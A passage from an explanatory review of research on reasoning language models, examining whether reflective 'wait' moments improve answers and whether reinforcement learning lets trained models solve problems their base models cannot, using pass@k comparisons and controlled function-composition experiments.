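All the starting models were instruction-tuned, so none of the runs was zero RL. In crosswords and Rush Hour, the reward included partial credit, and one part of the crossword reward grew with the length of the reasoning. The prompts also encouraged the models to reconsider. The mathematics prompt included an instruction to repeat the steps if the model spotted an error, and the crossword prompt supplied a sentence beginning with "Wait" to use when a check failed. The shifts therefore weren't entirely spontaneous,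 which makes their rarity more striking.

To see whether the pattern holds for stronger models, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran the same analysis on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, but the R1 figures look unreliable. R1's shift rate on MATH-500 is at most 0.25% in the main text but about 5% in an appendix table. R1's responses without shifts were right only 53–56% of the time, although DeepSeek reported 95.9% on this test for R1-Zero. Perhaps a length limit cut many responses off, or the grader failed to recognise correct answers. The search for shifts also covered only the first 4,096 characters of each chain of thought. R1-Zero's correct answers to MATH questions were longer than that on average, so the search could easily miss late shifts in a similar model.

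### Telling a model to reconsider

A better way to test whether reflection helps is to add some and see what happens. After each response, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro queried the model again with the same settings and an extra instruction: "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500 this raised the main model's accuracy by 8.41 points. It added 0.45 points on crosswords and 0.01 on Rush Hour. The table gives the results in mathematics, with the last two columns worked out from the paper's counts:

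| Model | First response | Second response | Wrong answers put right | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2% | 40.6% | 23% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1% | 61.1% | 34% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 40.0% | 22% | 37% |

The smallest model lost right answers at the same rate as it fixed wrong ones, but its score rose because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Qwen2.5-7B fixed a larger share of its wrong answers and lost a smaller share of its right ones. Llama, which is slightly larger, lost so many right answers that its score fell. The Llama result shows that the instruction to reconsider can lower accuracy, although the abstract says that triggered reconsideration "reliably improves accuracy" when the model is uncertain.

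D'Aliberti and Ribeiro compare the second response with the first, but they report no control in which the second response follows a neutral request such as "please answer again". The three other wordings they tried all suggest that the first solution may be wrong.

How much this matters depends on whether the model could see its first response, which is unclear from the description. If it couldn't, a plain second attempt would score about the same as the first on average, so the added instruction must have caused the gain. Even then, the cause could have been the phrase "step by step", which is well known to improve language models' answers. If the model could see its first response, it had a draft to build on and another 750 tokens to use, and a neutral request to try again might have helped just as much.

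The missing control is a bigger problem for the claim about uncertainty. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro measure uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In mathematics, the 20% of first responses with the highest entropy improved by 15.4 points on the second try, while the rest improved by 5.8. But some high-entropy responses will have gone badly by chance, and any new attempt would tend to improve on those. When the analysis holds the problem and the first result fixed, entropy makes no detectable difference for the main model. A smaller test with the three other wordings found a strong relationship, so the paper's results conflict.

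### Larger models and other tasks

A model can reflect often without improving its answers. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) describes a regular pattern in the chains of thought of R1, which was trained partly on worked solutions. The model restates the problem, reaches a first answer, and then goes back over the problem several times. The early passes often try something new, but later ones mostly repeat what the model has already considered, which the paper calls rumination. The paper also finds that, for each problem, R1 is most accurate within a certain range of lengths and substantially less accurate when its attempts run longer.

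The drop in accuracy at greater lengths is ambiguous in the same way as the low accuracy after "wait". The extra reasoning may cause the failure, or the model may reason for longer because it hasn't found an answer that holds up. Marjanović and colleagues found a similar best range of lengths in two later models, Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, although gpt-oss's reasoning follows a very different pattern.

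*Understanding Aha Moments* takes a more favourable view. It compares four small models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's solutions with instruction-tuned models of the same sizes, on Countdown and knights-and-knaves puzzles. On hard puzzles, models sometimes mix languages, repeat a phrase until they reach their output limit, or keep returning to the same reasoning. The paper calls this "reasoning collapse" and credits the aha moment with helping models avoid it. But the fine-tuned models had learned from whole solutions by a much stronger model, so they could be better at finishing puzzles for many reasons unrelated to reflective remarks.

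The same paper finds that sentences with phrases like "Wait" or "Is that possible?" tend to have low probability under the model, which suggests that it reflects when it is unsure. This would produce the selection effect described above. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro found that responses with higher average entropy contained more shifts in crosswords and Rush Hour, but fewer in mathematics. The two papers' measurements aren't equivalent, because one concerns individual sentences and the other whole responses.

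Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Aha Moment Revisited* that aha moments bring no measurable gain in models that work with images. They tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, all trained by reinforcement learning, and used GPT-4o to find responses that contained backtracking or verification. The strongest model was right in 65.5% of these responses, and it scored 61.9% overall on a set of geometry questions. For the weakest model, the figures were 28.1% and 31.0%. If both sets of figures come from the geometry questions, as seems likely, accuracy on responses with backtracking or verification ranged from about 3 points below a model's overall score to 5 points above it. These results are too mixed to show either a benefit or its absence, particularly since the questions on which a model reflects may be harder than average.

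Their other experiment suggests why reflection might fail. Each model wrote four answers to a question and then judged which was best. One model with 3 billion parameters scored 44.2% with a single answer and 46.4% when its most common answer was used, but only 27.5% when it chose the answer itself. It did slightly better at choosing, 31.6%, when it wasn't given the picture. A model that judges its own answers this badly would gain little from checking them. Another of the models, however, did about as well by choosing an answer itself as by using its most common one.

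### Noticing a conflict without repairing it

The models in these studies are small or date from 2025. *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026; a different team from DeepSeek's) tested eleven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on 400 rebus puzzles in Chinese and English. A rebus represents a word or phrase through pictures, similar sounds and the arrangement of characters, so solvers often have to reinterpret a clue.

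The team tracked three things through each chain of thought, rather than only counting reflective phrases: the current candidate answer, the clues the model had used, and whether those clues fitted the candidate. This shows where a revision fails. All the models sometimes identified a clue that contradicted their answer but then failed to improve the answer. Depending on the model, between 33% and 67% of the responses with such a conflict contained no effective revision afterwards. Models also failed to adopt some of the better interpretations they found. GPT-5.5 failed to adopt 8% of them, and ByteDance's Doubao 2.1 Pro failed to adopt 60%.

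Even so, final answers were more accurate than first candidates for all eleven models. The table shows five of them:

| Model | First candidate right | Final answer right | Wrong first candidates corrected | Right first candidates lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.5% | 15.9% | 11.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 50.0% | 58.4% | 22.8% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.6% | 19.4% | 6.5% | 5.4% |
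| MiniMax M3 | 10.5% | 12.8% | 3.9% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 42.2% | 42.8% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

Because this comparison is made within each response, it doesn't matter whether models reflect more on hard puzzles. But a first candidate may be only a provisional guess, so some of the gain may come from ordinary thinking rather than reconsidering. The figures also cover only responses with a visible first and final answer. For Doubao, those responses are far from typical, with 86.4% of final answers right, compared with 41.2% on all 400 puzzles.

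The amount of visible reasoning also varied between models. The average chain of thought was 105 characters for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about 19,200 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. A hundred characters is one or two short sentences, so the text from GPT-5.6 Sol is almost certainly a summary. Comparing how often different models reflect is therefore of little use here.

Both these results and d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's show that a model can write that something is wrong without being able to fix it. They differ on the net effect, perhaps partly because the models differ in size. Given the same instruction to reconsider, Qwen2.5-7B corrected more wrong answers and lost fewer right ones than the 1.5-billion-parameter model from its family, and most of the models in *AhaPro* are probably far larger than either. Longer training and longer responses could have the same effect, and the available comparisons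 don't separate the three. Size can't explain everything, since Llama-3.1-8B lost more right answers than the much smaller Qwen model. The *AhaPro* results also don't show that outcome rewards taught the newer models to revise, because those models were probably trained on worked solutions as well.

### Removing text instead of adding it

The most direct test of claim 4 would be to stop a response just before a reflective passage and have the model finish it many times, with and without the passage. The average accuracy would have to include responses with no mistake to correct. Most checks confirm an answer that was already right, so deleting one of them changes nothing, but checking could still improve accuracy overall because a few checks catch a mistake. Banning words such as "wait" would be a weaker test, because a model can test and reject ideas without using such words, as Qwen did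 in the Countdown experiment.

Guo, Qin and colleagues removed the reasoning before the reflection, rather than the reflection itself. They took 60 responses from Qwen 3.7 Plus and 44 from Qwen 3.8 Max in which the model had noticed a conflict while holding a wrong answer. Each model then continued either with its earlier reasoning in place or with only the puzzle and a short summary of the evidence and the conflict. Qwen 3.7 Plus kept its wrong answer 57% of the time with the earlier reasoning and 25% without it. For Qwen 3.8 Max, the figures were 48% and 9%.

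They mostly replaced it with another wrong answer. Correct repairs rose only from 6 to 11 out of 60 and from 5 to 7 out of 44. Removing the reasoning also led to more errors in a comparison group where the model's answer had been right. Earlier text therefore seems to hold a model to its first idea, whether that idea is right or wrong, which may be one reason reflection later in the same response achieves little. When Qwen 3.7 Plus got three fresh continuations without its earlier reasoning, the right answer appeared among them for 16 of the 60 puzzles, but the model selected it for only 10.

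Limiting the length of a model's reasoning also removes reflective text, along with other text. Marjanović and colleagues report that capping R1's chain of thought greatly reduced the computation it used, with little loss of accuracy. Much of what R1 writes after its first answer is re-examination, so a good deal of it must be unnecessary on the mathematics problems they used. This is stronger evidence than the poor accuracy of long attempts, because the researchers set the limit regardless of how much difficulty R1 had with a problem. The late checks could still matter on a few problems without much effect on average accuracy.

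Jiachen Zhao and colleagues intervened on single steps in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025), which *AhaPro* cites as evidence that some steps that look like checking or revision have little influence on the final answer. The paper's subtitle distinguishes "true" from "decorative" steps, which suggests that some reflective passages affect the answer and others don't.

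## Whether trained models solve problems their base models cannot

Researchers usually test claim 5 by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at the same problems and looking for problems that only the trained model solves. In most of these tests the trained model is far ahead on the first attempt, but the base model catches up after tens or hundreds of attempts and sometimes overtakes it. Researchers disagree about what this means, partly because they disagree about how many attempts should count.

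### How pass@k works

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Pass@k is this chance averaged over all the problems.

Researchers don't know *p*, so they have to estimate pass@k from samples. Drawing exactly *k* answers per problem and checking whether any is right gives a noisy result. It is better to draw a larger number *n*, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate

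$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that *k* answers picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are correct and *k* is 4. There are 1,820 ways to pick 4 answers from 16, and 495 ways to pick 4 from the 12 wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 495/1,820, or about 73%. Putting the observed success rate of 25% into the earlier formula would give 68%. That shortcut is too low on average, while the estimator is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is the true value. Its advantage disappears when *k* equals *n*, because the result for each problem is then 1 or 0.

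Suppose a base model succeeds on 2% of its attempts at each problem. After training, it succeeds on 90% of its attempts at 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The trained model would solve more problems with one attempt at each, but the base model would solve more with enough attempts.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 54.0% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 60.0% |
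| 16 | 27.6% | 60.0% |
| 46 | 60.5% | 60.0% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 60.0% |

The curves cross near 46 attempts. Here training has made the model much more useful to anyone who wants a single answer, but the model can no longer solve 40% of the problems. The crossing doesn't prove that the model learned to solve nothing new, because a model that gained a few problems and lost many would produce similar curves. It therefore also matters which problems each model solves.

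Developers also use pass@k to judge base models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses many attempts per problem because base models often make formatting errors and their answers vary a lot between samples. It reports that recent base models from Alibaba and NVIDIA can solve difficult tasks without worked examples in the prompt, even if only rarely.

### Base models that catch up

The best-known comparison is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, April 2025), published three months after R1-Zero. It tested zero-RL models that other teams had released, including Zeng and colleagues' versions of Llama-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. On six mathematics benchmarks, each trained model and its base model got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 128 or 1,024 attempts at each problem.

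On all six, the trained models led at first, but the base models overtook them between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Two models with especially strong AIME scores began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but eventually fell behind. The team found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics problems with pictures, although those runs started from models that had already been fine-tuned.

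They also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, using GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, and measured it as training went on:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
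| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-attempt accuracy on the training problems more than quadrupled, while the share the model could solve within 256 attempts fell slightly. This fits sharpening well. But sharpening still left a large gap. Even after 450 steps, the model solved far fewer problems on its first attempt than the base model solved within 256.

The decline doesn't always occur. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same base model, all six trained versions scored slightly above the base model's 96.2% on MATH-500 at 256 attempts. Three also matched or slightly beat the base model on the test problems from the table. These results are better evidence that training adds little at high *k* than that it always lowers the score.

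Part of the loss could come from trained models giving less varied answers. To test this, the team raised the trained model's temperature until its output was about as unpredictable as the base model's. That helped a little, but the base model still did better with many attempts.

### Whether the solutions were already there

Yue and colleagues also make the stronger claim that the trained models' reasoning paths already exist in the base model. As one piece of evidence, they compare which problems each model solved at least once. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, another starting model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, including one the starting model had missed.

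They also measured perplexity, which is calculated from the average log-probability of a text's tokens and is low when a model predicts the text well. For two AIME problems, they collected 16 responses from each model and computed each response's perplexity under the base model. The trained model's responses had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own responses, so they looked like text the base model was quite likely to write.

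Two problems are a small sample, and averaging over tokens can hide a decisive step that the base model would rarely take. Suppose a 500-token response contains one decisive token that the base model would choose only once in 1,000 times. That token makes the whole response 1,000 times less likely but raises its perplexity by only about 1.4%. Low perplexity therefore shows that the trained model writes much like the base model, but the base model might still rarely make the same key choices.

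Distillation gave a different result. A model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions solved clearly more problems than its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at every number of attempts. So the measure can detect new abilities, which makes the flat results for reinforcement learning more informative. But R1 is a much larger model, and the distilled model learned from hundreds of thousands of its solutions, so the comparison isn't between equal amounts of training.

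Most of the models that Yue and colleagues tested came from the Qwen2.5 family, which already reflected readily before training, so training may have taught them less that was new. They did not test Mistral-24B, whose trained version stayed well ahead of its base model at up to 128 attempts in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

### Lucky answers

Pass@k counts an answer as correct however the model reached it, so with enough attempts, lucky guesses can raise the score substantially. On an AIME problem, which has 1,000 possible answers, 1,024 random guesses would include the right one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%. Guessing this way would solve about 19 problems out of 30, as many as the trained Qwen2.5-7B solved.

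Luck probably favours base models, because their answers vary more. A model that gives the same wrong answer 1,000 times gets no benefit from the extra attempts. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, found that RLVR made final answers less varied in every model and benchmark they compared. (This is a different team from the other groups called Wu and colleagues in earlier sections.)

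Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers were just lucky guesses. They removed the 12 AIME problems that looked easiest to guess, and the curves kept a similar shape. They then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest remaining problems, those a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had solved seven of these. Leaving out one unclear case, it had at least one sound solution for five of the other six. The trained model had sound solutions for four of the six it had solved. On the hardest school word problems, the base model had sound solutions for 24 out of 25 and the trained model for 23 out of 25.

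Judging reasoning by hand is difficult. One problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain kinds of object, and the team prints one of the base model's solutions to it as correct. The model writes the right equation but gets a negative number, rejects this as impossible, and starts again. In its last attempt, it uses 1,924 for a sum that should be 2,024 and 805 for one that should be 905. It reaches the correct answer, 73, only because the two errors cancel. A generous reader might still accept the solution because the method is sound.

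Wu and colleagues describe CoT-Pass@K, a measure from a 2025 study by Wen and others that is based on both the reasoning and the final answer. Reinforcement learning looks better at encouraging correct reasoning on this measure than on ordinary pass@k. But lucky guesses can't fully explain how the base model caught up with the trained one, because it also caught up in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by accident.

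### Rare answers

Some critics accept that the base model's rare solutions are genuine but question whether they matter. Making 1,000 attempts takes only computing time if a program can recognise a correct answer, but otherwise the user has no good way to choose among the results.

If a base model counts as able to solve a problem whenever it has any chance of success, however small, then by definition training cannot enable it to solve new ones. A Go player who moves at random has a tiny chance of playing any game that AlphaGo Zero won, but nobody concludes that AlphaGo Zero learned nothing new. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random tokens would also spell out a solution eventually, but reply that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is few enough for a researcher to run.

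That reply is fair, but it makes the answer depend on how many attempts the base model is allowed. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in 1,000 to nine in ten. This is sharpening if 10,000 attempts count as practical reach, but closer to discovery if only 100 do. A claim of discovery therefore means little without the number of attempts.

### Why training might be unable to leave the base model's range

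There is also a theoretical reason to expect sharpening, since training can reward only responses that the model samples. Wu and colleagues analyse a simplified version of training that balances reward against distance from the base model. For a single question, the best possible result is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{q(y)\,e^{\beta R(y)}}{Z}$$

Here $q(y)$ is the base model's probability of writing response $y$, and $R(y)$ is 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it isn't. A larger $\beta$ gives reward more weight relative to staying close to the base model, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. If $q(y)$ is zero, $\pi(y)$ is zero too, so training can't add a response that the base model could never have written.

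In practice $q(y)$ is never exactly zero. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model's final calculation gives every token some positive probability, so every response within the length limit is possible. The strict version of the argument therefore rules out none of these responses. The practical limit is how rare a response can be before training fails to find it.

$\beta$ determines how much one such update can change the model's success rate. If $e^\beta$ is 50, the update multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 50. On a question that the base model answers correctly 2% of the time, the success rate rises to about 51%. On a question that it answers correctly once in a million times, the rate rises only to about one in 20,000. But some developers, including DeepSeek, replace the reference copy with the latest model as training goes on, and each replacement allows another such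 update. After four rounds, the odds would have grown by a factor of 50⁴, or 6.25 million, and the model would answer the one-in-a-million question correctly about 86% of the time.

That calculation assumes that training takes account of every possible response. A real run with 16 rollouts per question would almost never see a one-in-a-million success, so something else has to raise its probability first. Practice on easier problems could do this, because the same weights handle all of them. For example, if a solution depends on 20 separate choices and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, it would find the whole solution about once in 29 billion attempts. If practice on other problems raises the accuracy of each choice to 90%, the model would find the whole solution in about 12% of attempts, without training ever having to sample it while it was rare. Researchers can test whether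 models really combine skills like this by controlling which skills a model has beforehand.

In practice, pass@k often falls after training. The formula also implies that this should never happen for any *k*, because it raises the total probability of correct responses for every question. But the formula treats each question separately and assumes perfect information, whereas real training uses one set of weights for all questions and reinforces whichever solutions were sampled. These differences probably cause the losses, which may therefore reflect current methods more than anything inherent in learning from rewards.

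### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open the possibility that most runs stop too early. *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, argued that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve if it continues for long enough. They used a form of GRPO with several additions meant to keep the model exploring, and regularly replaced the reference copy. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions, so this wasn't zero RL.

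Wu and colleagues, four of whom had also worked on *ProRL*, then compared its model with the starting model at much larger numbers of attempts. Some of their tests came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, where they concentrated on tasks that *ProRL* had described as hard for the starting model:

| Task | Start, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Largest number of attempts | Start | ProRL |
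|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard set | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 0% | 88% | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| BoxNet | 2% | 10% | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Leg counting | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |
| Family relationships | 14% | 84% | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

In graph colouring, the solver assigns colours to points so that no two connected points share a colour. With 20 points, the trained model succeeds almost at once, while the starting model needs thousands of attempts to come close. The team counts this as an expansion of what the model can solve, but the starting model was still improving at 4,096 attempts and might have caught up with more attempts. A strict definition of discovery would therefore exclude this gain, although it would matter to any user.

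The trained model had seen Reasoning Gym problems in training and had learned the answer format. The starting model often used a different format, such as another notation for fractions or spaces inside a word, so Wu and colleagues had to clarify the prompts and loosen the rules for reading answers. Otherwise, some of the starting model's correct answers would have been marked wrong, and learning the format would have looked like learning to reason. They suggest that the remaining gains may have come from the model getting better at combining steps it could already do separately, or from it still learning to present answers properly.

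Across 3,404 problems from many benchmarks, a later version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved and failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Wu and colleagues conclude that losses outweigh gains, and they found the same pattern in every model they tested.

The raw counts make the imbalance look larger than it is, because the starting model had already solved 2,563 problems and left only 841 unsolved. The trained model lost 6.8% of the solved problems and gained 5.7% of the unsolved ones. Those rates are fairly close, especially since the unsolved problems are presumably the hardest. In some other models, the difference is too small to mean much. One with 14 billion parameters gained 16 problems and lost 23, which could easily be chance.

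A model may also be able to solve a problem that it failed on every attempt. After 8,192 failures, a researcher can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about one in 2,700. Most of the mathematics tests used about this many attempts, but many of the other tests used 2,048 or fewer.

In one of two further experiments that test the effect of training more directly, Wu and colleagues followed a model through 300 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO. On two of the six benchmarks, the number of problems it could solve in 256 attempts rose partway through training but ended below its starting level. On a set of olympiad problems, the share it could solve fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. More training therefore reduced the number of problems the model could solve, although this recipe lacked some of *ProRL*'s additions.

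The other comparison used two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one trained with DAPO and the other with supervised fine-tuning on the same dataset. On Minerva, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of problems on the first attempt, and the fine-tuned model solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 66.9%, the base model 63.2%, and the DAPO model 55.2%. This comparison is fairer than the one with DeepSeek's distilled model because both methods started from the same model and data. Fine-tuning on worked solutions can teach a model methods it would rarely have tried, whereas rewards mostly strengthen the methods it already uses.

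### Similar gains without training

If reinforcement learning only sharpens a model, some other way of sampling from the base model should give similar results. Karan and Du (2025) tried this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, with a method that uses no training, reference answers or program to check solutions.

They sample from a power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power such as 4 and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Likely responses become much more likely, and unlikely ones almost disappear. This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the probabilities for each token separately, without accounting for what can follow.

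Suppose a solution can begin in two ways. Opening A has a probability of 44% and always leads to the same continuation. Opening B has a probability of 56% but splits evenly between two continuations, so each complete response has a probability of 28% and the most likely complete response begins with A. Squaring the probabilities of complete responses raises A's share from 44% to 55%. Squaring the probabilities of the openings, as a lower temperature would, reduces it to 38%. The power distribution thus favours openings whose probability is concentrated in a few continuations. This may help in mathematics, where a likely first step can fail to lead to a solution.

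Calculating the power distribution exactly would mean considering every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate it:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The procedure picks a random point in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The procedure compares the two versions. It usually keeps the one that the base model considers likelier, after correcting for how readily the rewriting step produces each. Sometimes it keeps a less likely one, which stops it from getting stuck.
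4. After several rounds of rewriting, the model adds the next block.

This sampling method nearly matched a model trained with GRPO on MATH-500. It did better on programming problems and a test of general helpfulness, though the GRPO model had been trained on mathematics. It also beat the GRPO model when each was given several attempts per problem, because its answers stayed more varied. It needs more computing for every answer, since the model writes much of its text several times. Later work, such as *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026), uses entropy to guide this kind of sampling.

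These results show that a base model's most likely complete solutions can be about as accurate as a trained model's first attempts. That is strong evidence that sharpening could produce gains of this size, but it doesn't show that GRPO works by sharpening. The choice of models also matters, because two of the three were Qwen2.5 models, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which could complete more than half of the MATH-500 questions from memory. A model gives memorised solutions a high probability, so a method that favours likely text would find them. The same method might help much less with a model whose most likely solutions are wrong.

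### A rise that levels off

Tang and colleagues tracked pass@1024 during the early training of *Ring-Zero*, a far larger model. It rose at first and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept climbing. They conclude that the model first learns to solve problems it couldn't solve before (discovery), then becomes more reliable on the problems within its reach (sharpening).

This differs from the GRPO run in the table above, where the share of problems solved in 256 attempts never rose. Model size may explain the difference, since a larger model has more unused knowledge to draw on. The rising length limit in *Ring-Zero*'s training could also explain it. If the tests used the same limits, some problems would have become solvable just because the model had room to finish. A base model that uses the wrong format or seldom stops properly could also gain at 1,024 attempts without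 learning any new mathematics. Testing the base model with its best prompt and the full length limit would separate these possibilities.

The plateau could also mean either that the model stopped discovering new solutions or that it had solved so many of the test problems that few were left. Testing it on harder problems would show which explanation is right.

Tang and colleagues say the early phase expands the model's reasoning boundary, but they also call pre-training a "rigid upper bound". Both statements can be true only if they refer to different limits. The early phase expanded the set of problems the model solved within 1,024 attempts, which is the only limit they measured. The supposedly fixed limit is what could in principle be built from the knowledge in the pre-training text. They also call the new reasoning patterns "dormant" before training, which suggests that by "discovery"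 they mean something close to what others call very strong sharpening.

### Teaching at the edge of a model's ability

GRPO can't learn from problems on which every rollout fails, yet those are the problems that could extend what a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this by training in three rounds. At the start of each round, they let the current model attempt every training problem up to 256 times and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. They picked ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it hadn't solved at all, and fine-tuned it on a teacher model's worked solutions to them. Then they ran GRPO on problems of a suitable difficulty.

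The experiments used five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, tested on MATH-500 and the 2024 and 2025 AIMEs. With 256 attempts, average scores rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered them by 0.5. The final models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had left unsolved. The totals also imply that the final models failed about 38 problems that the starting models had solved. Gains therefore exceeded losses, whereas Wu and colleagues found the reverse for ordinary training.

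Two details make the result less convincing. A problem counts as unsolved if a model failed it in all 256 attempts, but the model's true success rate could still be as high as 1.2%. Some counts of unsolved problems also disagree with the printed scores. For one Qwen model, the scores imply 53 but the count is 86, though the totals across all five models are close.

The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models, an 8-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from a later version of R1, got only 15.2% on MATH-500 with one attempt. Wu and colleagues measured 85.0% on the same test for a much smaller and older model of the same kind. Perhaps a length limit cut off many of the responses, or the grader couldn't read the answers. If so, some of the 226 problems may have become solvable because the model learned to finish within the limit or to write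 its answer in a form the grader could read.

Ordinary RLVR also did unusually badly in this study. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's single-attempt score on MATH-500 from 17.7% to 24.0%, while the curriculum raised it to 63.9%. Yue and colleagues had reached 74.4% from the same base model with plain GRPO. The two teams used different training problems and may have used different test settings, but showing that the curriculum outperforms ordinary training would take a stronger baseline than this one.

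Even if the gains hold up, they don't show what outcome rewards can do alone. Training used only about 60 worked solutions, for 20 problems in each of three rounds, but Cai and colleagues chose those problems because rewards provided little or no training signal on them. Their main comparison doesn't include a version with the same choice of problems but without worked solutions, so it can't separate the effect of the teacher from that of the curriculum.

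## Tests on tasks built so that prior skill is known

When a trained model solves a problem that its base model failed a thousand times, the solution may have been in the pre-training text. Nobody can rule this out with ordinary models, because the text runs to trillions of tokens and developers rarely release it. Some researchers therefore invent a task, teach a model certain skills, check that it lacks others, apply reinforcement learning, and then test for the skills it lacked. Zhao and colleagues also controlled the pre-training data in *Echo Chamber*, but they traced which existing format became dominant, while the experiments below look for new abilities.

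### Twenty-five invented functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters, and gave them names such as func_16 that reveal nothing about what they do.

Suppose *f* removes vowels and *g* deletes any letter that matches the one before it. Then *f* turns "cocoa" into "cc", and *g* turns "cc" into "c", so *g*(*f*("cocoa")) is "c". In the other order, *g* leaves "cocoa" unchanged, because no two neighbouring letters match, and *f* then gives "cc". A model that can compute each function perfectly on its own will still get *g*(*f*("cocoa")) wrong if it applies only one of them or applies them in the wrong order.

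The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, they showed the model each function's definition and collected its correct responses. They then deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so that it had to learn what each name meant. The second stage was reinforcement learning. The model saw only the names, and received a reward of 1 for the right output and 0 otherwise. It practised on some of the functions, and the team tested it on combinations of the others.

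A copy that practised only single functions reached about 90% accuracy on them, but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on combinations of three or more. Copies that practised pairs, with or without single functions, improved on longer combinations they had never practised. Their accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on three functions and from 1% to 15% on four.

The first copy scored near zero on three-function problems, although a model that gets each function right 90% of the time and simply applies three in order should solve about 73% of them (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). Accuracy per function probably falls when the input is the long, odd string that another function has produced, but that can hardly explain such a low score. The model failed mostly at combining the functions. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the errors on three-function problems. Before practice on pairs, more than half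 of the responses ignored the combination altogether, and over a third misread its structure. After practice, no response ignored the combination, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in a single function.

They also tried supervised training on the same pairs, repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own correct solutions, much as Zelikman and colleagues had done. This added less than one point on three functions.

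With many attempts per problem, the results depended on difficulty. On problems with one or two functions, the first-stage model caught up with the trained one, as Yue and colleagues had found on ordinary benchmarks. On problems with five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Yuan and colleagues argue that benchmarks of mixed difficulty hide such gains because most of their problems also need other skills or are ones the first-stage model can already solve.

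The new ability also carried over to Countdown, a game of using arithmetic to reach a target number. A model that had learned the basic moves of Countdown, but had no reinforcement learning, solved about 17% of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and training that included pairs of functions raised it to 35%. A model that had the same training on pairs but had not learned the basic moves of Countdown failed completely.

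The reinforcement learning stage used only outcome rewards, but the whole procedure isn't zero RL, because the model was instruction-tuned and had imitated worked solutions for the single functions. Two passes through 116,000 single-function examples may have taught the model to expect one function per prompt, and practice on pairs may only have undone that habit. The failure of supervised training counts against the simplest version of this explanation, since examples of correct solutions to pairs should have undone the habit too. Testing the original Llama on nested functions, with the definitions shown, would check this directly.

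### Controlling all three stages

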